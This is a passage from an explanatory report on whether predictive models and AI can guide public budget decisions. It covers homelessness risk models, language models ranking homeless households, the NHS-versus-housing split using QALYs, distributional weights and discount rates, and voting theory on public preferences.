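The model could be valuable, but only if the help works. As a rough estimate, suppose the county helped 100 high-risk people, 24 of whom would otherwise have become homeless. If the 71% figure were right, the help would prevent about 17 cases at a cost of some $38,000 each, not counting staff. If the true effect were half as large, each case prevented would cost about $76,000. Without the model, the county might help 100 people of average risk, and each case prevented would cost about $130,000 even with the full 71% effect. The trial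 will test the help for people whom the model selected, but it will not directly show whether experienced caseworkers would have selected better.

### The most vulnerable, or those who would gain most?

American homelessness services generally prioritize the most vulnerable households, while hospitals sometimes prioritize the patients who would benefit most, who may not be the most vulnerable.

In a 2022 experiment, Amanda Kube and colleagues showed 458 online workers ten pairs of homeless households from St Louis, Missouri, and asked which household in each pair should get longer-term housing and which should get a bed in an emergency shelter. Some participants also saw a model's estimate of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, with no advice about whom to favour. According to a summary of the results in *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), some people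 tended to favour the higher-risk household and others the lower-risk one, which was more likely to do well. Seeing the predictions strengthened each person's existing tendency and moved undecided people towards the lower-risk household.

Caseworkers weigh how vulnerable a household is against how much it would gain from help. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), by Pokharel, Das and Fowler, used machine learning to study past decisions and found that most departures from the usual pattern involved less vulnerable households. Some of those departures gave intensive help to households that stood to gain a lot from it. A model that only copied the official score would not make these exceptions.

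### Language models ranking homeless households

A caseworker could paste two files into a chatbot and ask which household needs a home more. Pokharel and colleagues tested this in 2025. They first gave the ten pairs of households from Kube's experiment to eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models had only the facts about each household, they, like the human participants, did not consistently favour either the higher-risk or the lower-risk one. When they had only the risk predictions, all but one consistently favoured the lower-risk household. A city that wanted to prioritise the most vulnerable households would need to tell the model to do so.

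The researchers then tried something closer to the real task, ranking everyone on a waiting list. They used assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St Louis. Because the assessments were confidential, they chose two small models, from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, that could run on their own computers. The models compared about 40% of all possible pairs, and an algorithm combined the answers into a ranking. Households ranked higher if they won more comparisons, especially against other high-ranking households.

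They ran the whole exercise twice. Each model's two rankings were compared on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no relationship, and they scored between 0.03 and 0.48. A family near the top of the list in one run could easily be near the middle in the next, and a model this inconsistent is no use as a replacement for the VI-SPDAT. Agreement with the VI-SPDAT scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, though that alone would not prove the models wrong, since researchers have criticised the VI-SPDAT for racial bias and poor prediction.

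A follow-up study, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), used rewritten instructions and got much more consistent results. The new instructions defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years after receiving help, and asked for a short explanation with each choice. The table shows how well two runs of the same Meta model, Llama 3 8B, agreed in each study.

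| Group | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The studies used different measures of agreement, but the 2026 measure usually gives lower figures for the same pair of rankings, so the improvement is real. Clearer instructions probably explain much of it, although other settings may have changed too. This is encouraging for a public body but also slightly alarming, because a few sentences in a prompt can determine whether the ranking is meaningful, and whoever writes them also defines "vulnerable".

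Two runs can also agree while each contains contradictions. A model might put family A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, and no ranking can satisfy all three choices. For *n* households, the researchers count these circular triples and calculate:

consistency = 1 − circular triples ÷ the largest number possible for *n* households

For long lists, this score is close to 1 minus four times the proportion of triples that are circular. When ranking families, Alibaba's Qwen model scored 0.79, so about 5% of its triples were circular, compared with 25% if the choices were made by coin toss. Llama scored higher, at 0.87, but its two rankings agreed less well than Qwen's did. The researchers recommend checking both measures before using a model, starting with a sample of about 30 cases. If the sample contains many contradictions, collecting more comparisons will not fix them.

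Neither check can detect consistent unfairness, so a model that always put White families first would score perfectly on both. In the 2026 study, a model's answer occasionally named one household as its choice and then gave reasons for the other, and the researchers had to use a second model to work out which household the answer favoured.

Both ranking exercises used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's leading models. A current model would probably produce fewer contradictions. Someone would still have to define vulnerability for it, and the only way to find out whether its ranking helped people would be to follow what happened to them.

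### Better predictions or more places?

A council with money to spend on homelessness could improve its model or pay for more places. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out when each is the better buy. Suppose the council can help a fraction α of the people who might benefit, and γ is the correlation between the benefit its model predicts for each person and the benefit they actually get. If benefits vary between people according to a normal distribution (a bell curve), then roughly:

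gain from slightly more places ÷ gain from slightly better prediction = γ ÷ α

For example, if the model explains 9% of the variation in benefit, the correlation is 0.3. If the council can help 5% of people, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.05, or 6. Helping another 1% of people would do about six times as much good as raising the correlation by 0.01. The council should pay for the extra places unless they cost more than six times as much as the improvement to the model. The ratio is usually higher when the benefit is a yes-or-no outcome, such as finding a job.

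Extra places matter more when places are scarcer, even though choosing well also seems more important then. When a council can help only a few people, many of those just below the cut-off would benefit nearly as much as those just above it, so an extra place is worth a lot even if the model is mediocre.

The result holds only if most people benefit from the help, which is true of a home but not of an invasive medical test. It also requires a planner who knows what places and better predictions would cost, and who values the total benefit, with no extra weight for the worst off. Finally, Perdomo assumes that the model predicts how much each person would gain from the help. A model that predicts who is at risk may do worse, and the council might then gain more by changing what its model predicts than by making the same prediction more accurate.

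*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses data on German jobseekers to study a related problem, how to find the people most likely to stay unemployed. Even if officials choose people at random, the first priority is often to have enough capacity to see 5–10% of jobseekers. Once officials can see more people than there are in the group they are looking for, and predictions are already very accurate, improving accuracy further adds little.

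Sierra Leone and Greece were right to invest in prediction. Sierra Leone relied on donated medicines and often had enough of them in total, so better allocation for $30 a month was a bargain. Greece would have needed about 85% more tests to match Eva's results by testing at random, and it didn't have the staff. Allegheny County, by contrast, already has a reasonable model and a long waiting list. It could keep refining its scores for years, but an applicant who scores 7 and gets no home might gain more from a few extra flats.

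### How much of this carries over to a national budget?

The medicine and testing systems had advantages that a finance ministry lacks. A pack of malaria tablets does the same job in any clinic, so the medicine system's developers could add up shortages across the country. Even Allegheny, which allocates only one kind of help, had to decide how much a night in jail should count compared with a night in a shelter. A Chancellor choosing between hospitals and homes would have to compare far less similar things, with no agreed scale for doing so.

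The systems also divided existing supplies. Sending tablets from the warehouse to one clinic did not change how many there were. A finance ministry, however, can increase its budget by borrowing or raising taxes, and a large building programme can itself make each home more expensive to build.

The effects of a national budget would also take longer to measure. Sierra Leone's software had new figures every quarter, and Eva could use the results of recent tests. A council home that ministers fund in 2027 may not have tenants until 2030, and any improvement in their health will take longer to appear. By then the ministers and the model will both have changed. Sierra Leone also had more than 1,000 facilities to compare, whereas a country has only one national split between health and housing, so nobody can let software set half of it and compare the results.

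Machine allocation looks much more promising at the lower levels of a budget. NHS England could let software propose how to divide a fixed stock of equipment between hospitals, starting in a few randomly chosen areas. Councils could follow Los Angeles and choose at random among equally eligible households when a prevention fund runs short. Officials could also draw on Eva and reserve a small part of a fund for places where records are poor. They might find that hard to defend in the first year, because some of the money would go to areas where the data showed no special need.

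House-building grants would be harder to test than any of these. The systems in Allegheny and Los Angeles ration homes and help that already exist, and neither chooses where to build or which developer to pay. A model that chose between bids could look successful by picking schemes that would have gone ahead without a grant. To check this, Homes England could compare schemes that narrowly won a grant with schemes that narrowly missed one. It would have to track the unsuccessful schemes for several years and check whether the winners had hired builders away from nearby sites.

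## Can a model calculate the best split between hospitals and homes?

A computer can find the best split in a fraction of a second if someone specifies what each pound would achieve and how much weight each achievement gets. The method is ordinary economics and doesn't need AI. The hard part is getting the inputs right. In the example below, which uses official British values where they exist, changing any one of five inputs by about 2% switches the best use of £1 billion from new homes to the NHS.

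### The problem on paper

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to divide between several purposes. It has to

choose x₁, x₂, … to maximise w₁B₁(x₁) + w₂B₂(x₂) + …

subject to x₁ + x₂ + … ≤ M

Here x₁ might be spending on hospitals and x₂ spending on homes. B₁(x₁) is the total benefit from that hospital spending, measured in pounds so that analysts can add it to the benefit from homes. The weights w are multipliers that make some benefits count more than others. M is the budget.

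If each extra pound does a little less good than the one before, then at the best split

w₁ × marginal benefit of x₁ = w₂ × marginal benefit of x₂ = … = λ

If the last pound spent on hospitals did £3 of weighted good and the last pound spent on homes did £2, the government could gain £1 of weighted good by moving a pound from homes to hospitals. It could keep gaining this way until the last pound did equal good in both. That shared value, written λ (lambda), is also the good that one more pound of budget would do. A purpose gets nothing if even its first pound would do less good than λ.

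Governments mostly choose between whole projects. Thirty candidate projects can be combined in more than a billion ways, but officials usually don't have to check them all. They can rank the projects by benefit per pound and fund them from the top until the money runs out. This works well if no project is large compared with the budget.

Ministers often add a rule that a programme must reach a minimum number of people or places. Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, works out what the best plan looks like then. It funds a project if

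benefit − λ × cost + ν ≥ 0

where ν (nu) is a bonus for reaching one more person or place. The bonus is zero if the plan would meet the minimum anyway. In the following invented case, four towns propose one project each, the budget is £10 million, and ministers insist on helping at least three towns.

| Town | Cost (£m) | Benefit (£m) | Benefit per pound | Score if λ = 4 and ν = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
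| A | 5 | 20 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| B | 5 | 13 | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An official who ranked the projects by value would fund A and B, for a benefit of £33 million, but this would break the rule. The best plan the rule allows funds A, C and D, for a benefit of £29 million, and skips B even though B is better value than C or D. The rule therefore costs £4 million of benefit, and it works like a bonus of about £6.5 million for each town helped. Ministers who wrote such a rule would probably not know they had set that price.

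Cerulli finds that ranking by benefit per pound comes close to the best plan when the minimum is easy to meet or when everyone costs about the same to help. It goes wrong when costs vary widely and the minimum is hard to meet. A simple rule that includes the bonus does nearly as well as an exact solution, so the method can work without much computing power. But it relies on estimates of how much each person would gain, and governments have evaluated too few of their programmes to supply many of those.

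### £1 billion for the NHS or for homes

Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or two years at half of full health. The health department's economists have assumed that the NHS gains one QALY for each extra £15,000 it spends, a figure from University of York research on how local health spending affected deaths. At that rate, an extra £1 billion would produce about 66,700 QALYs.

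To compare these QALYs with homes, analysts need to give them a monetary value. *greenbook* (Coverdale, 2026), the manual for a software package that applies the Treasury's appraisal rules, gives the health department's value as £70,000 per QALY in 2024 prices. At that value, the 66,700 QALYs are worth about £4.67 billion.

For homes, the usual measure is the benefit-cost ratio, the estimated money value of a project's benefits divided by its cost. Suppose affordable homes have a ratio of 2. This figure is illustrative, not official, and actual schemes vary a great deal. Then £1 billion spent on homes produces £2 billion of benefits, far less than the same sum would produce in the NHS.

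The result changes if the analysts apply a distributional weight, which counts a pound of benefit for more when it goes to a poorer person:

weight = (median income ÷ household's income) ^ exponent

The exponent determines how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. The Treasury used 1.3 until 28 October 2026, when it updated the Green Book and adopted 1.25, according to Coverdale. For tenants on half the median income, the new weight is 2 to the power of 1.25, or 2.38.

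| Use of £1 billion | Value of benefits |
|---|---|
| NHS, at £15,000 per QALY | £4.67 billion |
| NHS, at £30,000 per QALY | £2.33 billion |
| Homes, unweighted | £2.00 billion |
| Homes, weighted with the new exponent (1.25) | £4.76 billion |
| Homes, weighted with the old exponent (1.3) | £4.92 billion |

With the weight, homes move ahead of the NHS, but by only £90 million. The new exponent came from Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned. They put the plausible range at 1 to 1.5. The homes would be worth £4.0 billion with an exponent of 1 and £5.7 billion with an exponent of 1.5, so either option could come out ahead within that range.

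### Three prices for a year of health

The health side of the comparison is just as unsettled. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the NHS in England should pay for new medicines, used to approve most that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. It has since raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000, according to its guide to the change.

The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that this was the first formal increase since NICE was founded in 1999, and that it formed part of a trade agreement. The health department proposed giving the Health Secretary a new power to direct NICE on its thresholds. NICE accepted this on the grounds that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends.

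NICE expects the change to add three to five medicines or new uses of medicines a year. It already recommends 91% of the roughly 70 it evaluates. Spending on branded medicines is officially forecast to rise by £3.3 billion, or 25%, between 2025/26 and 2028/29, and the health department will pay for this from the increase it had already received in the 2025 spending review, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*.

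If the NHS really can gain a QALY for £15,000 in other care, then the £35,000 it spends to gain one QALY from a medicine could have produced 2.3 QALYs. Ministers may still think this worthwhile because they also want to support the life sciences industry, but the QALY calculation does not include benefits to the industry.

A year of full health (a QALY) costs the NHS about £15,000 in ordinary care, NICE will pay up to £35,000 for it, and the Treasury's appraisals value it at £70,000. These figures measure different things, so they can all be right. But if they are, every extra pound for the NHS produces health worth £4.67, and a model given these inputs would move money into health from most other purposes until a QALY became much more expensive. Either the NHS is badly underfunded by the government's own standards or at least one of the figures is wrong. A finance ministry should settle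 which before it lets software use them to allocate money.

NICE also varies the price it will accept per QALY by patient. For very rare diseases, it can accept £100,000 to £300,000, and it can allow for severe health inequalities. In effect, these adjustments give some patients' health gains more weight than others', and the NHS has used them for years.

### Is it fair to weight only the homes?

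There is a decent argument for multiplying the benefits of homes by 2.38 and leaving the health benefits alone, although it looks unfair. A distributional weight corrects for the fact that £100 is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. If analysts valued health by what each patient would pay, a rich patient's year of life would count for far more than a poor patient's, and they would need a weight to correct for that. But they value a year in full health at £70,000 for everyone, which already removes the effect of income. Adding the weight would raise that value to £166,000 for a patient on half the median income and leave it at £70,000 for one on the median. Some people would defend this because poorer people tend to die younger, and the NHS inequalities weight has a similar motive, but valuing poorer patients' health more highly goes well beyond correcting for income.

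The argument is narrower than it seems. Good medical care also lets people go back to work and saves their relatives the cost of looking after them. These are financial benefits, and when they go to poor households they deserve the same weight as a tenant's. If analysts applied the 2.38 weight to just 1.5% of the health benefits, the NHS would again rank above house building.

Some of the value of a housing scheme usually goes to landowners, builders or neighbours, so only the part that reaches low-income tenants should be weighted. If half of the £2 billion went to households on median incomes, the weighted total would be £3.38 billion and the NHS would come out well ahead. Health gains within the housing ratio should also stay unweighted if analysts have already valued them at the standard £70,000.

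Freeman and Groom ask the Treasury to think carefully about whether to compare each household's income with the median or the mean. In a country where the mean is 20% above the median, using the mean would raise the weight for these tenants from 2.38 to 2.99. The increase would cancel out if analysts weighted both sides, but if they weight only the homes, it adds another £1.2 billion to the homes' weighted value.

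Freeman and Groom found that departments currently use these weights inconsistently, and they recommend routine use. An AI that compared bids from different departments would need them all to use the weights consistently. Otherwise, a department could improve its ranking simply by applying the weights when its rivals had not.

### How much should benefits in 2056 count?

Homes produce benefits for decades, so the comparison also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future benefits when they compare them with present ones. For a benefit *t* years away and a discount rate *r*:

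present value = benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t

Until October 2026 the standard discount rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, and health had its own rate of 1.5%. Some projects used both. A guide for flood defence schemes, *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, told analysts to apply the lower rate to risks to life and to mental health, and the standard rate to most other things. A benefit of £1 a year for a century was worth £54.36 at the health rate and £29.81 at the standard rate.

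The old standard rate came from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg + L

Pure impatience, δ, was 0.5%, and the risk of catastrophe, L, added 1%. Expected growth in consumption per person, g, was 2% a year, and μ, which plays the same role as the exponent in the distributional weight, was 1, so μg added another 2%, bringing the total to 3.5%. Officials left μg out of the health rate, which reduced it to 1.5%, because they reasoned that richer people gain less from an extra pound but not from an extra year of health.

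Freeman and Groom recommended a single rate of 3% for the first 30 years, falling to 2.5% and later to 2.25%. The Treasury adopted this schedule on 28 October and withdrew the health rate, according to Coverdale. The table shows what £1 million of benefit 30 years away is worth under the old and new rules.

| Rule | Present value |
|---|---|
| Old standard rate, 3.5% | £356,000 |
| Old health rate, 1.5% | £640,000 |
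| New rate, 3% | £412,000 |
| New rate, if the value of health grows by 1.5% a year | £644,000 |
| New rate, if the value of health grows by 2% a year | £746,000 |

The last two rows matter because Freeman and Groom did not intend to downgrade health. They want analysts to price QALYs in each future year and then discount the money as usual. They suggest that analysts could assume by default that the value of a QALY grows by about 2% a year. That assumption would have produced nearly the same value for future health as the separate health rate when the standard discount rate was 3.5%, but it produces a higher value at the new 3% rate. The dispute over how to treat future health is now about the growth rate instead of the discount rate, and fewer people will notice it.

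The new rate also raises the present value of benefits from buildings more than from short-lived services. The increase over the old standard rate is about 11% for a home that provides the same benefit every year for 60 years, but less than 3% for a service whose non-health benefits last ten years.

The new rate depends partly on a growth forecast, which a better model might have improved. The old forecast of 2% was poor by 2026 because it reflected the years from 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom replaced it with 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25 and added a term of −0.5% for rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875%. They settled on 2% after comparing this with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines. The remaining 1% is for the risk that projects bring the least benefit when the country is poorest. It was a compromise between the roughly 0.5% their welfare model supported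 and the 1.9% implied by financial markets.

AI could improve the growth forecast and perhaps the estimates of risk, but it could not discover the right value of δ, the rate of pure impatience. Some philosophers and economists think δ should be zero, which would reduce the discount rate to 2.5% and make the £1 million worth £477,000.

Freeman and Groom also recommend that officials stop testing their results against other discount rates, because the Treasury should have one view of what counts as social welfare. This prevents departments from choosing whichever rate suits them, but it could also hide how much a result depends on a compromise. For projects that affect several generations, however, Freeman and Groom want officials to publish the yearly benefits before discounting. For now, bids might use different rates. The Department for Transport expects to release updates in December 2026,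 including discount rate changes in the *TAG data book*, its collection of appraisal values.

### Nurses, builders and falling returns

In the example so far, the whole £1 billion goes to one side because the last pound does as much good as the first. In practice, returns fall as spending rises. If all hospitals try to recruit at once, they bid up the wages of the same nurses, and each QALY costs more.

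Suppose the cost per QALY starts at £15,000 and rises by £2,000 with each extra £100 million spent on the NHS, while the return on homes stays the same. The NHS should then receive money until an extra pound there does only as much weighted good as a pound spent on homes. The table shows how the best split changes with the tenants' income.

| Tenants' income, as a share of the median | Weight | Stop funding the NHS when a QALY costs | NHS | Homes |
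|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | £35,000 | £1,000m | £0 |
| 76% | 1.41 | £24,800 | £490m | £510m |
| 50% | 2.38 | £14,700 | £0 | £1,000m |

The £2,000 is invented, and the split in the middle row depends heavily on it. If the cost rose by £4,000 with each £100 million, the NHS would get about £250 million in that row. A machine-learning model designed to estimate effects could help find a realistic figure, since hospitals hold years of data on staffing, wages and treatments.

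Returns on homes would fall too, and probably faster. An extra £1 billion is about half a percent of the NHS's yearly running costs but a quarter of the average yearly spending on the affordable homes programme, and builders can't quickly increase their output by a quarter. Analysts can add a limit on the number of builders to the formal problem. The solution then includes the value of one more builder, just as λ gives the value of one more pound. If that value is high, training bricklayers may do more good than a larger grant. But training takes a few years, so a model that covers only next year's budget would never select it.

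These methods suit small changes. Freeman and Groom think a standard discount rate is adequate for smaller, simpler projects, but want a full analysis of the largest ones, which may change economic growth. On that view, a Chancellor could use the £1 billion calculation to decide where to put a modest sum, but not to redraw the entire budget.

### Homes that keep people healthy

The benefit of hospital spending depends partly on housing spending. A family that moves out of a damp flat may need fewer hospital appointments, and a hospital can discharge an elderly patient sooner if the patient has a suitable home to go to. The formula at the start treated hospitals and homes as separate, so it has to be changed to include the effect of each on the other.

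Whether the benefit-cost ratio for homes already includes health gains could easily decide the result. If £1 billion of homes also produced 5,000 QALYs that the ratio had left out, those QALYs would be worth £350 million, almost four times the gap between the two options. If the ratio already included them, adding them again would be double counting. Analysts would have to check which benefits the ratio includes.

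When an official combines several projects into a place-based business case, Coverdale's software can raise or lower their total benefits by up to half to allow for how the projects affect each other. The default adjustment is zero, and the official types in the number, which somebody still has to work out.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

A minister who hires too many agency nurses can hire fewer next year, but a housing estate built on the last large site beside a hospital will be there for at least 60 years. For irreversible decisions, Freeman and Groom recommend real options, a method that puts a value on keeping a choice open.

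Imagine the government owns such a site. Homes built there now would be worth £10 million after costs. A new hospital wing would be worth £25 million if the local population grows quickly and nothing if it doesn't, and each is equally likely. On average the wing is worth £12.5 million, so a model that compared only these two options would rank the wing first. But suppose officials will know in two years whether the population is growing. If they wait, they can build the wing if it is needed and the homes if it isn't. Discounted at 3%, that plan is worth about £16.5 million on average, £4 million more than building the wing today.

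Governments can overuse the argument for waiting, since there is always some reason to wait, and families in temporary accommodation suffer from the delay. But a model that only maximised expected value today would miss the option of waiting unless its designers had included it among the choices.

### Benefits without a price

The Treasury does not use a single calculation to divide money between hospitals and homes. Its guidance, *The Green Book (2026)*, defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that covers risk, cost to the public sector, who gains, and benefits that officials cannot express in pounds. Ministers choose the objective, and the rules help officials compare ways of meeting it. The *Green Book Review 2025* says that a project with a benefit-cost ratio below 1 is not automatically poor value, and that the Treasury does not simply rank projects by their ratios.

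Governments can now put a rough price on some things that once had none. Coverdale's manual includes the Treasury's value for wellbeing, which is £13,000 in 2019 prices for raising one person's life satisfaction by one point out of 10, on a scale starting at 0, for one year. If moving 1,000 families of three out of temporary accommodation raised every member's life satisfaction by one point, the benefit would be £39 million a year. With the Treasury's low and high values, the range is £30 million to £48 million.

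Some benefits are harder to price, such as a child being able to stay at the same school, or knowing that a hospital is nearby in case you need it. An optimising model counts anything without a price as zero. If officials instead asked a language model to read the whole business case and make the balanced judgement, its answer would no doubt sound sensible, but it would give the unpriced benefits a weight that nobody had chosen and that might change with the wording of the request.

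### Simulating a government's spending

Policy Priority Inference, a method developed by Omar Guerrero and Gonzalo Castañeda, simulates how public spending affects many development indicators, such as child mortality or the share of people in overcrowded homes. It avoids putting prices on benefits.

Analysts supply the past values of each indicator, the government's targets, its spending on each area, and measures of how well it supervises its officials. They also supply a network of estimated links between indicators. For example, better sanitation might tend to come before a fall in childhood infections.

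In each round of the simulation, a central government divides its money between policy areas. The officials in each area put some of the money to good use and waste or pocket the rest, and they adjust their behaviour according to what they gained last time and whether anyone caught them. Well-used money and progress on linked indicators both make an indicator more likely to improve. The government then uses the results to divide the money again. Analysts tune the model until its indicators finish roughly where the real ones did. They can then change the budget, run the simulation many times and see which targets the government would reach sooner.

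Guerrero and Castañeda have worked with the United Nations Development Programme and with governments in Latin America. One of the more useful results is a list of bottlenecks, which are indicators that hardly change in the simulation however much money they receive. If hospital waits were on that list, ministers would have a reason to look at how hospitals work before increasing the budget.

The method has serious limits as a guide to splitting money between hospitals and homes. Most indicators have one value a year, so there is little data to tune the model on. Analysts often estimate the links between indicators from correlations, which can arise without one indicator affecting the other. The simulation also assumes that programmes will work as they have in the past, so it can't assess a new kind of treatment or house. And although the method uses no prices, it still needs weights, because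 somebody has to decide whether a budget that brings hospitals closer to their target is better than one that does the same for housing.

A study of Brazilian cities illustrates that last problem. *Machine Learning Simulates Agent-Based Model Towards Policy* (Furtado and Andreão, 2022) starts from a simulation of households, firms and banks in which city governments could help poor families by buying them homes or giving them rent vouchers or cash. In the original simulation of Brasília, vouchers and cash did best, while buying homes did worse on most measures than having no policy.

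Furtado and Andreão wanted results for 46 metropolitan regions under many more assumptions, which would have taken far too long to simulate directly. They trained a random forest on 11,076 completed runs to predict a run's outcome from its settings, then used it to predict the outcomes of a million more. This is a good use of machine learning because it lets analysts test whether a policy looks best only under one convenient set of assumptions. But the random forest imitates the simulation, so it can't correct mistakes in how the simulation models landlords or builders.

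To train the model, Furtado and Andreão had to define "optimal". They counted a run as optimal if it was in the top quarter for economic output and the bottom quarter for inequality. They explain this choice openly, and users can substitute another pair of measures, such as unemployment and household consumption. None of the measures they list covers overcrowding or health, so housing a family better would not directly improve the score of a policy of buying homes.

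### Which inputs are facts, and which are choices?

The Green Book asks officials to calculate switching values, the points at which a change in one assumption would change the decision. The table gives them for the £1 billion example, starting from the version in which homes lead by £90 million.

| Input | Value used | NHS wins if it is | Could better data settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS cost per QALY | £15,000 | below £14,700 | Yes, in principle |
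| Benefit-cost ratio of homes | 2 | below 1.96 | Mostly, apart from the prices inside it |
| Tenants' income, as a share of the median | 50% | above 50.8% | Yes |
| Value of a QALY | £70,000 | above £71,400 | Partly |
| Exponent in the distributional weight | 1.25 | below 1.22 | Partly |

Better models could greatly improve the figures in the top three rows. Councils and landlords know roughly what their tenants earn, and researchers could estimate the NHS's cost per QALY much more precisely with linked records and more trials. Even so, nobody is likely to measure the return on £1 billion to within 2%, so a good model would show the two options as too close to rank.

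The last two rows mix evidence with choice. Researchers can study what people would pay for better health, or how much less an extra pound matters to the rich, but they can't show that the government ought to use one value for every patient, or that it should use people's own spending habits to judge what is fair between them. Weighting homes but not health is also a choice, as are the length of time to count, the value of δ and any rule about minimum coverage.

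A calculation whose answer changes so easily can still be useful, because it states weights that every budget contains anyway. When Healey cut every department's capital budget by the same percentage, he implicitly treated the last pound in each as doing equal good, though surely nobody believed that. A minister who picks homes over hospitals has put some value on a QALY, and it could be £5,000 or £500,000 without anyone finding out. Critics can challenge the value once it is written down, as they can the weights in the NHS formula. NICE publishes its threshold, which is partly why The Pharmaceutical Journal could ask where the money for more expensive medicines would come from.

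Written weights also have drawbacks. Ministers can often agree on a budget without agreeing on the reasons for it, and a published price for a year of life would make that harder. Officials can also tune a weight until it gives the answer they want, as the housing ministry did with its formula, or change it for reasons that have little to do with what it is meant to measure. The NICE threshold is supposed to reflect what health is worth to the NHS, but it went up as part of a trade deal. However, the public knows this only because the threshold was written down as a number.

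On balance, it seems better to write the weights down, as long as officials publish results for a range of weights and state which ones change the ranking. A Chancellor who saw the table above could still choose the homes, but would have to defend a particular weight, or name something the calculation leaves out and explain why it matters more.

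## Can AI learn what the public wants its money spent on?

A Chancellor defending the weight given to health or housing might prefer to say that the public had chosen it. Governments can rarely claim this, because asking people properly about a budget is expensive and many never reply. AI could make asking much cheaper. A language model can interview thousands of residents at once, summarise their answers, or guess what those who didn't reply would have said. But people want different things, and somebody still needs a rule for turning their wishes into one budget.

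### Three voters, three priorities

Suppose three voters have to decide what should have first call on £1 billion.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hospitals | Homes | Tax cuts |
| Ben | Homes | Tax cuts | Hospitals |
| Cara | Tax cuts | Hospitals | Homes |

Of three voters, Ann and Cara prefer hospitals to homes, Ann and Ben prefer homes to tax cuts, and Ben and Cara prefer tax cuts to hospitals. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result. Tax cuts win if the three vote on hospitals against homes and then put the winner up against tax cuts, but hospitals win if they start with homes against tax cuts.

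They could instead give two points to a first choice and one to a second. Each option then gets three points. Now suppose Ben moves tax cuts to the bottom of his list. Hospitals get four points, homes three and tax cuts two. Hospitals now beat homes, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of this kind has some such fault. Arrow considered rules that can turn any set of individual rankings, of three or more options, into one consistent ranking for the group. No rule can do this and also meet these conditions:

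- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails because it can go in a circle, and the points system breaks the second condition. More computing power does not help. Even with a perfect record of all three voters' rankings, a model would run into the same circle, and its developers would have to decide which condition to give up. The theorem rules out the idea that a single correct public ranking always exists and that a clever enough model could find it, but it doesn't make democracy impossible or every budget equally good.

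There are several ways round the theorem. For example, if the only question is how much to spend on hospitals, and each voter likes a figure less the further it is from their own, majority voting settles on the middle voter's figure. But majority preferences can go in circles again when the money must be split among three purposes.

Arrow's theorem also covers only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the voters score each option out of 10.

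| Voter | Hospitals | Homes | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cara | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 23 | 13 |

Homes win clearly, because Cara hardly minds whether the money goes to hospitals or homes. But adding the scores assumes that an 8 from Ann means the same as an 8 from Ben, and it rewards exaggeration. If Cara claimed to value hospitals at 10 and homes at 0, hospitals would win by 20 to 18.

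Discussion can help too, because people sometimes change their rankings when they hear each other's reasons. If Ben came to prefer hospitals to tax cuts, the circle would disappear and hospitals would beat both alternatives. But a discussion may not end this way.

### Agreeing on how to decide

Health services have long had to choose between conflicting values. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a study of a programme to manage waiting times, points out that no overarching theory resolves these conflicts. Cost per QALY covers benefit and efficiency, but people also care about other things.

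The American scholars Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a way to proceed anyway, called accountability for reasonableness. They developed it for health maintenance organisations, American insurers that also arrange their members' care, according to *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting*. Its premise, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains, is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. The parent of a child with a rare disease and a doctor who runs a vaccination programme may never agree on how much one patient's extra year of life is worth, but they might still agree that whoever decides should explain why and listen to objections.

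*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the four conditions that a fair process has to meet:

- **Publicity.** The public can see both the decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that "fair-minded" people would accept as relevant, meaning people who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
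- **Appeals.** People can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can revise it.
- **Enforcement.** Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

Suppose a model recommends closing a maternity unit to pay for 400 homes. Publishing the unit's score of 0.71 would not satisfy the relevance condition, because residents could not tell from it why the unit should close. "The next unit is 15 minutes away and has spare beds" is a reason that residents could check and dispute. A prediction that 62% of residents would support the closure may be relevant, but the other 38% are still owed an explanation.

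Critics think the framework relies too heavily on the word "fair-minded". A taxpayer and a homeless family may each regard the other's reasons as irrelevant, and the framework provides no way to decide who is right. A health authority could also meet all four conditions and still treat people badly, for instance by giving little to groups that seldom appeal. The publicity condition only requires officials to tell the public their reasons, and does not give the public a share in the decision. Some researchers have therefore proposed a further condition, that officials reduce differences in power between participants.

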